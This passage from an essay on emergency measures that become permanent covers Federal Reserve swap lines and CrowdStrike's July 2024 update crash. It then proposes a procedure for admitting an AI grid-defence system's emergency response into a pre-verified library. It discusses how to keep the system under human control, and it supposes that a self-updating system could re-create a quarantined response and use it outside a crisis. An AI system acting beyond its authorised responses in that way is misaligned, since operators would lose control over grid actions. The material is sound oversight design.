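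On 12 December 2007, the Federal Reserve agreed to provide up to $20 billion to the European Central Bank (ECB) and $4 billion to the Swiss National Bank through swap lines lasting up to six months. In October 2008 it removed the limits for the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Japan and Switzerland. It eventually opened lines to 14 foreign central banks, which together owed it more than $550 billion in December 2008.

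The lines expired on 1 February 2010, but banks again had trouble getting dollars during the Greek debt crisis. In May the Federal Reserve reopened lines with those four central banks and Canada's. It extended them several times, and on 31 October 2013 the six central banks made them standing arrangements with no end date.

The emergency process skipped fewer of the usual checks here than in the other cases, because the Federal Reserve already had legal authority for swap lines and its policy committee voted on them. Congress did not have to approve the lines in 2007 or the decision to make them permanent in 2013. In 2010 it ordered an outside audit of the Federal Reserve's crisis lending, including the swap lines, but the auditors had no power to decide whether the lines should become permanent.

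There is a good case that the central banks had learned from experience. The lines had worked through a severe crisis, and the Federal Reserve had lost no money on them. It had also tried going without them and needed them again in about three months. When the pandemic disrupted markets in March 2020, the lines with the five central banks were already in place, so nobody had to negotiate them during the panic.

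Critics could still object that the swap lines widened the Federal Reserve's role. It now has a standing arrangement to support banks in other countries, through central banks that it chooses. Foreign banks may borrow more dollars because they expect help in a crisis. Jeffrey Lacker, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, opposed the swaps because he thought they amounted to fiscal policy, which elected politicians normally decide. The lines have run for years without losses, which answers the worry that they are risky but doesn't settle who should decide whether to offer them.

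The earlier trend also suggests a ratchet in Higgs's sense. The Federal Reserve had run a network of swap lines since 1962, mainly to manage exchange rates, but it let most of them lapse in 1998. It opened new ones for 30 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then let them expire. Nothing in that history suggests that in 2007 it was already moving towards standing lines with five central banks, so the crisis probably had a lasting effect.

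The Federal Reserve's crisis measures did not automatically become permanent. During the pandemic, it opened temporary swap lines with nine more central banks and let them expire at the end of 2021. But in July 2021 it made another pandemic measure, which lets foreign central banks borrow dollars against US government bonds, a standing facility.

### CrowdStrike's fast path

CrowdStrike, an American security company, protects computers with a program called a sensor, which runs partly in the core of Windows, where a mistake can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company could update the program.

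CrowdStrike put new versions of the sensor through automated and manual testing, installed them on its own machines, and gave them to early adopters before releasing them to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. A second kind of update, called Rapid Response Content, changed what the sensor looked for without changing its code. An automatic validator checked these updates, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, and customers couldn't delay them.

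The fast route in this case was a normal part of the product, built so the company could keep up with attackers. The other three cases each involved a declared emergency that ended. This case shows what can happen when an organisation routinely trusts a route with fewer checks.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The feature's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that nobody noticed because the tests, including all 12 automated cases, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

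The first update for the feature went out on 5 March, after a stress test. Three more followed in April, and all four worked. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more, one of which required the sensor to check the 21st value against a specific criterion. The validator approved that update on the assumption that the sensor would receive 21 values, but it received fewer. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have and crashed Windows.

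CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million machines, and the crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again.

The company gave three reasons why it had released the July updates: the testing in March, its trust in the validator, and the earlier successful updates. The last is weak evidence even on generous assumptions. Suppose that each update independently had a probability p of crashing machines. The chance that four in a row would work is

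(1 − p)⁴

Even if half of all such updates caused crashes, four in a row would succeed about 6% of the time. Ruling out a crash rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 consecutive successes.

The four earlier successes were even weaker evidence than that, because all of those updates had a wildcard in the 21st field. CrowdStrike could have released a thousand more like them without learning anything about the missing value. The July update used the feature in a way that none of them had.

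The validator compared each update with a sensor definition that did not match the real sensor. This was a failure of the model, the term m in the earlier inequality. More checks against the same definition would have given the same wrong answer.

CrowdStrike afterwards corrected the number of values, made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it, and began testing every field without a wildcard. It also introduced staged releases for Rapid Response Content. A new update first goes to a small group of machines, then to a larger group if nothing goes wrong during a waiting period. If something does go wrong, the company can withdraw the update. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) lists this as complete by 6 August, less than three weeks after the crash. Customers also gained control over when and where to install these updates.

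Staging an update, by sending it to a few machines first, can limit the damage from a mistake that nobody predicted. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines first, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. Staging also makes the other machines wait for protection. In this case the wait would probably have done little harm, because the update was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike had used its fast route, as part of regular operations, for an update that does not appear to have been urgent.

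### Which measures faced a real second test

Hydroxychloroquine was not simply carried over into normal medicine, because researchers tested it to a higher standard and the FDA was willing to reject it. The other measures meet those two conditions to different degrees:

| Measure | Higher standard later? | Real chance of rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 | Yes, in large randomised trials | Yes, and the FDA revoked it |
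| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | Yes, with longer follow-up and factory inspections | Yes, though the evidence was already strong |
| French police powers | Yes for each search, less clearly for the powers themselves | Yes for each search, but little for the powers as a whole |
| Federal Reserve swap lines | No, although there was much more experience | Some, since the lines had lapsed once |
| CrowdStrike's updates before July 2024 | No | Very little after the validator approved them |

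The vaccine's approval was more than a formality if bad results would have led the FDA to refuse it, even if good evidence made approval very likely. Refusal would have been extremely awkward, because Americans had already received well over 100 million doses. The hydroxychloroquine decision is some reason to think that the FDA would still have acted on bad results, but it is only one case, and the FDA had far less at stake in an old malaria drug than in the main vaccine of the pandemic.

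France's move from emergency to permanent powers was partly learning and partly carry-over. The medicines reading fits the rules for individual searches. A prefect has to meet a stricter standard than under the emergency, and a judge outside the prefect's control refuses about one request in eight. The reading fits the decision to keep the powers less well. Parliament could have refused, and the Constitutional Council did remove parts of the law, but the government and the Senate committee both wanted the powers to be permanent. The ministry also interpreted the evidence on security zones in such a way that few results could have counted as failure.

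The swap lines are more surprising, because they did badly on the formal conditions, yet the decision to keep them still looks mostly like learning. The institution that created them also made that decision, and it did not apply a higher standard. But it had let them expire, and when dollars ran short again it gained evidence about going without them, which the other three institutions lacked. A temporary lapse can therefore partly substitute for a formal review, if going without the measure for a while is safe. Resolving Lacker's objection would still need a decision from Congress.

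CrowdStrike's updates were the clearest example of carry-over before July 2024. Each successful release made the next one easier, although nobody had examined whether the two tested the same thing. Staged releases changed this, because an update can now be rejected at each stage based on its effects on real machines.

The timing of a second test also matters, because people come to depend on a measure while they wait. In an invented example, a measure does $1 million more harm than good each year, and the operator is planning for the next five years. If withdrawing the measure would cost $2 million, the operator would save $3 million by withdrawing it. If engineers have since rebuilt other systems around it and withdrawal would cost $8 million, the operator does better to keep it. An honest reviewer could therefore keep a measure in the fifth year that they would have rejected in the first.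 The FDA reversed its decision on hydroxychloroquine after 79 days, before hospitals had organised much around the drug.

When France moved the searches from emergency law into ordinary law, officials had to get more approval for each one than before. Promoting response 201 would have the opposite effect, because the AI shield could then use it without a crisis or anyone's approval. The single decision to admit it therefore has to provide all the scrutiny that the French system divides between Parliament, the Constitutional Council and a judge who considers each search.

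## Rules for admitting an emergency response to the pre-verified library

Adding an emergency response to the library can get around a sunset clause. If the board lets the shield's authority to invent responses lapse on 31 March, but engineers have already added response 201 to the library, the shield can still use that response to change protection relays in April, without an emergency trigger, a time limit or a compulsory audit.

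Promoting responses can also reduce the need for synthesis authority, because the shield doesn't need it for an attack that the library can already stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grid faces ten attacks in 20 years that none of the original 200 responses fits, and that six of them repeat earlier ones. An operator who promotes a good response after each new attack would have to open synthesis authority four times instead of ten. Promotion gives the shield lasting permission to use a particular response, but that can be better than temporary permission to try almost anything if engineers understand the response well.

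### Standard changes in IT

The closest existing practice is IT change management, the procedures organisations use to control changes to their live computer systems. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2026) describes the three categories in ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services. A normal change needs review before anyone makes it. Staff make an emergency change immediately, to restore a service or prevent a failure. A standard change is a common, low-risk task with a written procedure and a history of success, so staff can make it without asking the organisation's review board each time. A standard change resembles a response in the library, and an emergency change resembles one that a shield makes under synthesis authority.

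Emergency changes get their review afterwards. Washington State's technology agency, WaTech (2023), lets staff postpone the usual separation of duties in an emergency but expects proper approvals to follow. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Change Management System Process Guide* (VCU Technology Services, 2016) requires staff to document an emergency change within one business day. The board then looks for a way to remove the cause of the emergency. For the battery attack, that might mean repairing the flaw in the batteries, which could make response 201 unnecessary.

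An emergency change that worked must still meet further requirements before it becomes a standard, or pre-approved, change. VCU Technology Services requires staff to submit every candidate as a normal change first, and the board votes on whether to add it to the pre-approved list. EGI (2022), a European federation of research computing centres, has a similar rule, although one successful change can be enough to start the process. Mojaloop's *Change management*, written for an open-source payments system, requires at least three successes, and Stanford University IT's *Change Types* requires three to five trouble-free runs through the normal process.

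Response 201 is neither common nor low-risk, so an IT department would not make it a standard change. The department would review it before every use, which a grid operator can't do during a battery attack. A shield's library will therefore contain responses more dangerous than the changes on an IT department's list, so it should be harder to add a response to the library.

The power industry already has rules for automatic responses this drastic. In North America, a remedial action scheme monitors the grid for preset conditions, such as the loss of a transmission line, and then acts without waiting for a person, for example by disconnecting customers or cutting a power plant's output. *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), a standard from NERC, the body that sets the grid's reliability rules, requires outside approval before a new scheme goes into service.

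### How little a success proves

The estimate that CrowdStrike would have needed about 300 successes to rule out a 1% crash rate comes from a general formula. If response 201 works n times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate p is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
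|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A response that has worked once could still fail 19 times out of 20. Engineers probably have good reasons to think response 201 is much better than that, but those reasons come from physics and simulation, not from that one success. Experience alone can't provide much reassurance, because if a battery attack comes once in five years, 300 uses would take 1,500 years.

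By the same formula, Stanford's three to five runs give a bound of 63% after three runs and 45% after five. That may be acceptable for a routine server update, which staff can usually reverse and already had reason to consider low-risk, but it would be a poor basis for letting a machine change protection relays.

The formula also assumes that later uses take place under the same conditions as earlier ones, but an attacker can change them. An attacker who has watched response 201 work once could time the batteries to switch as each neighbourhood reconnects, which might make the swings worse. Even 300 successes against the first version of the attack would be little evidence that the response works against the second.

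Promoting an emergency response to the library may encourage attackers to trigger it deliberately. Once the shield always responds to the same signs in the same way, an attacker can imitate those signs to make it disconnect neighbourhoods. This might take far fewer batteries than a real attack.

### Taking response 201 through the procedure

No operator is publicly known to use the procedure below. It combines grid rules, IT practice and AI research, and is applied here to response 201, assuming the battery attack came in January.

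Quarantine begins when the crisis ends. Engineers gradually return the relays to their old settings and move response 201 to a store from which the shield can't run it. This is stricter than the IT rules, which let staff make an emergency change first and get approval later. If the shield's software updates itself on recent events, the shield could learn from the crisis, later produce a near copy of response 201, and treat it as a variation on an old library response. In Shajari's design, an agent that has learned something relevant to its authority keeps that authority only if the evidence also supports the changed agent. Engineers could apply this by running the pre-attack version of the shield until they have tested the new one. If the log shows that the shield used response 201 or a near copy outside a crisis, the quarantine has failed. The operator should then suspend synthesis authority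 at that site and find out how it happened before anyone considers promoting response 201.

Next, the engineers write down when the shield may use the response. NERC requires the owner of a scheme to list the conditions that trigger it, the actions it takes, and any studies showing that those actions work in those conditions. The conditions for response 201 might be that thousands of batteries are switching in step and the frequency swing exceeds a stated size. The entry might also limit the response to ten minutes and to the dozen substations where the shield first used it. If the shield could instead choose any 12 of the grid's 40 substations, the entry would cover about 5.6 billion combinations. Stanford's pre-approved templates can leave details such as a server's name open, but one new value in a familiar template can do great damage, as it did in CrowdStrike's July 2024 update.

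NERC's rules have a gap that a shield's operator should not copy. An owner needs new approval to change what a scheme monitors or does, but not to change only the level at which it starts. In NERC's example, a scheme that starts when two lines carry more than 500 megawatts could be reset to start at 450 without a new review. A few such adjustments to response 201 would recreate the threshold route inside a single library entry, so reviewers should approve the numbers as well as the design. If the engineers can't define conditions that sensors can check, response 201 stays out of the library, though they could keep it as a written procedure for human operators.

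Third, the engineers verify response 201 to the same standard as the other 200, while no attack is under way. They add synchronised batteries to the grid model, along with attackers who know how the response works. The *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011), from the US standards agency NIST, describes testing changes in an environment isolated from the live system. It also puts the testing tools under change control, because a faulty tool can pass a dangerous change.

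NERC's standard adds a test for accidental activation, which people could easily forget after a success. Unless a scheme can do only limited damage, the grid must stay stable and avoid cascading outages even if a single faulty component sets the scheme off. Response 201 might work well against an attack and still fail this test, because disconnecting neighbourhoods on a calm evening could itself cause swings on the grid. If verification fails, the engineers can narrow the conditions or redesign the response, then return to the previous step, but they shouldn't relax the standard just because the response worked in January.

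The fourth step is to check how response 201 interacts with the existing entries. NERC requires this check for remedial action schemes, and NIST notes that changing one part of a system may affect others. One existing response reroutes the operators' commands over a backup link. If that link is slow, the commands that reconnect each neighbourhood could arrive late. Another response might split the grid into islands, and some could be too small to cope with neighbourhoods disconnecting in turn.

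The number of checks grows faster than the library. Adding k responses to a library of N creates

kN + k(k − 1)/2

new pairs. One new response creates 200 pairs, but 20 create 4,190, of which 4,000 combine a new response with an old one and 190 combine two new ones. At an hour of simulation each, the 4,190 checks would take one computer about 25 weeks. Several computers could share the work, and engineers could rule out some pairs because the responses can't run at the same time. However, the same 20 additions also create 437,140 new groups of three, which nobody could study one by one. A simpler protection is to limit how many responses the shield may run at once. If response 201 conflicts with an old response, engineers can forbid the shield to combine them, or redesign one of them and verify it again.

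The response then goes through a staged trial, for the same reason that CrowdStrike now releases its updates in stages. The engineers can't wait for real attacks to test response 201, so they first run it in shadow mode, in which the shield records when it would have used the response but sends no commands. If it would have acted during a thunderstorm, the conditions for using it are too loose. After warning customers and hospitals, the engineers then try the response at one substation on a quiet night, and later at three substations. This tests the relays and the timing, but not the response's effect on a real attacker. If something goes wrong, the engineers restore the old settings and return to verification, because the model failed to predict how the grid would behave.

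People who did not build or deploy response 201 then decide whether to admit it. The University of Central Florida's IT department (UCF IT, 2016) wants different people to be responsible for building, testing and making a change. NERC gives the review of a remedial action scheme to the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid, partly because the coordinator is less likely to have a business interest in the scheme. The coordinator has four months to respond, unless the parties agree on another schedule, and the scheme's owner must resolve every problem the coordinator finds. For response 201, the shield's vendor could answer questions but would have no vote. If the reviewers refuse, they give written reasons and the response stays in quarantine. The engineers should need new evidence to reapply, since otherwise they could keep asking until the reviewers gave in.

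The reviewers' decision covers every later use. In its guidance on routine IT changes, Virginia Tech tells staff to "Treat procedure approval as pre-approval for execution." It also warns against letting procedures become outdated, so the final step is to give the entry an expiry date. NERC requires a new evaluation of each scheme at least every five years. Two years might suit response 201 better, because the number of home batteries is changing quickly. Evidence-based expiry could end the entry sooner.

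NERC also requires the owner to analyse, within 120 days, each occasion when the scheme acted or should have acted but didn't. The operator could do the same for response 201, and return it to quarantine after a harmful failure or when its date passes without a new approval. Before quarantining it, the engineers should check whether any other response has come to depend on it. Short lifetimes create more work, because engineers would have to verify 110 entries a year if all 220 in an enlarged library lasted two years, compared with 44 if they lasted five. It makes sense to reserve short lifetimes for responses that could do the most harm.

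### How well change management works

The best figures come from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their systems in 2019. According to the FCA's *Implementing technology change*, these were the shares that caused an incident:

| Type of change | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|
| All changes | 1.6% |
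| Major changes | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | 1.5% |

Emergency changes had less review beforehand but caused slightly fewer new incidents than average. This seems to count against a demanding procedure, but it can't show whether promotion is safe, because the figures don't follow changes that began as emergencies and later became standard. The FCA suggests that staff may take more care in an emergency, but also that firms might not have recorded further trouble as a new incident because one was often already open. The changes also differed in kind. An emergency change might restart one failed service, while a major change might replace a firm's payment system.

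Some firms classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies, compared with 3% to 5% across the sample. The FCA found a link between emergency changes and old technology, so some of these firms may have had more breakdowns. But an emergency label also gets a change through faster. UCF IT's policy states that missing the board's deadline does not make a change an emergency, which suggests staff had been tempted to label late changes as emergencies.

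The review boards may not have been checking much. They approved over 90% of major changes, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA suggests that many boards work more like "flight control", scheduling changes instead of assessing them. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board isn't assessing changes, because people may learn to submit only good proposals. French judges approved almost 90% of requests to search homes, but their refusals were still a real check. A board that never refuses anything is harder to defend. A grid operator could test its reviewers by occasionally sending them a proposal with a known flaw.

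DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on software delivery, makes a stronger objection to outside review. DORA's 2019 research found no evidence that formal approval by people outside the team was associated with fewer failed changes. It found that such approval slowed teams down, so they released larger batches of changes less often, which was associated with more failures. DORA recommends automated tests to catch mistakes early and review by colleagues, so the person who approves a change is still not its author.

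DORA's finding is a good reason not to let promoted responses accumulate. If reviewers admit 20 at once and the grid then behaves strangely, engineers will struggle to identify the cause. The finding is a weaker reason to drop outside review for something like response 201. Software teams can often detect a bad change within minutes and reverse it, but nobody can undo the destruction of a transformer. DORA objects to outside review partly because distant reviewers may not understand a change. NERC's guidance partly avoids this problem by recommending independent reviewers who are experts in planning, operations, protection and telecommunications.

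### Simpler rules

An operator could avoid all this work by never promoting an emergency response to the library. The library would then grow only through ordinary proposals, and no emergency response could become permanent by entering it. But if the same attack came back, the shield would need synthesis authority again to stop it, and would again use a response that nobody had verified. After several repeats, the operator would have a strong argument for renewing that authority every year, so refusing to promote individual responses could make the broader authority to invent them permanent.

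The opposite rule would promote a response to the library automatically after a clean audit. This is fast, and nobody can quietly block a useful response. However, an audit checks only whether the shield acted properly on one evening, and the same response can be unsafe on most others. Auditors might also feel pressure from the vendor if they knew that a favourable report would enlarge the library. Some IT products come close to automatic promotion. *Standard Change Candidates*, part of one vendor's documentation, describes software that finds changes an organisation makes repeatedly without trouble and proposes them as standard changes. A manager can accept or reject each one, and requests that match an accepted change skip the review board by default.

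Automatic promotion is more reasonable for responses that can't do much harm, such as blocking a single outside address for an hour. NERC has a similar category of "limited impact" schemes, which can't cause or contribute to a cascading outage or other serious instability even if they fail or start by mistake. They are exempt from some of the design tests but still need approval. An operator could use a short procedure for low-harm responses and keep the full one for those that touch protection relays. The choice should depend on the worst harm a response could do, because a good record in one crisis is weak evidence of how much harm it could do in another.

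A third rule would retire an old entry for each new one. The library would stay at 200 responses and 19,900 pairs, and engineers would have to decide which entries they still need. But attackers can return to old methods, perhaps especially after learning that a defence has been retired. Engineers might also retire the least-used entry, which could be the one meant for a rare disaster. NERC requires a review before an owner retires a scheme, and the owner must justify why the grid no longer needs it.

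A cap on the number of entries also wouldn't stop an operator from swapping a harmless decoy for response 201. A limit on the equipment that library responses may touch would control such swaps better. For example, the operator could allow no more than three entries that change relay settings. A fourth would have to replace one of the three or wait for the regulator to raise the limit.

The full procedure has a serious drawback of its own, because a known attack has no verified response until the work is finished. Suppose the engineers finish in November, ten months after the attack, and there is a 30% chance of a repeat before then. If a repeat would cause a $50 million blackout and the operator has no other response, the expected cost of waiting is $15 million.

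Promoting response 201 immediately might cost far less than waiting, or nearly as much, depending on how often it would start by mistake. Suppose it would fail against one repeat attack in ten, which adds an expected $1.5 million. If it also has a 20% chance of starting by mistake during those ten months and causing a $50 million outage, the total expected cost is $11.5 million. If that chance is only 2%, the total is $2.5 million. All these figures are invented. Before verification, the engineers don't know which chance is closer to the truth.

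Letting a duty engineer release response 201 could make the quarantine safer. Engineers can't draft a new response within a minute, but the duty engineer might be able to confirm one that is ready. When the shield detects the same kind of attack, it could therefore prepare response 201 and run it only if the engineer agrees. If this stopped two in three repeat attacks, the expected cost of waiting would fall from $15 million to $5 million, ignoring the engineer's own mistakes. The operator can reduce that cost further by starting verification the day after the attack, with a model, test equipment and reviewers already in place. DORA similarly advises organisations to make their normal process fast enough for emergencies.

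The human release could also become permanent if the engineers never finished the verification. The FDA's emergency authorisations had no fixed deadline for a product's second examination. The operator should therefore set one for response 201, perhaps 30 November, and end the human release that day even if the verification is incomplete. Reviewers could allow one short extension if a specific test is still running. After that, the engineers would have to submit response 201 as a new proposal, and the grid would rely on its fallback responses until the reviewers approved it.
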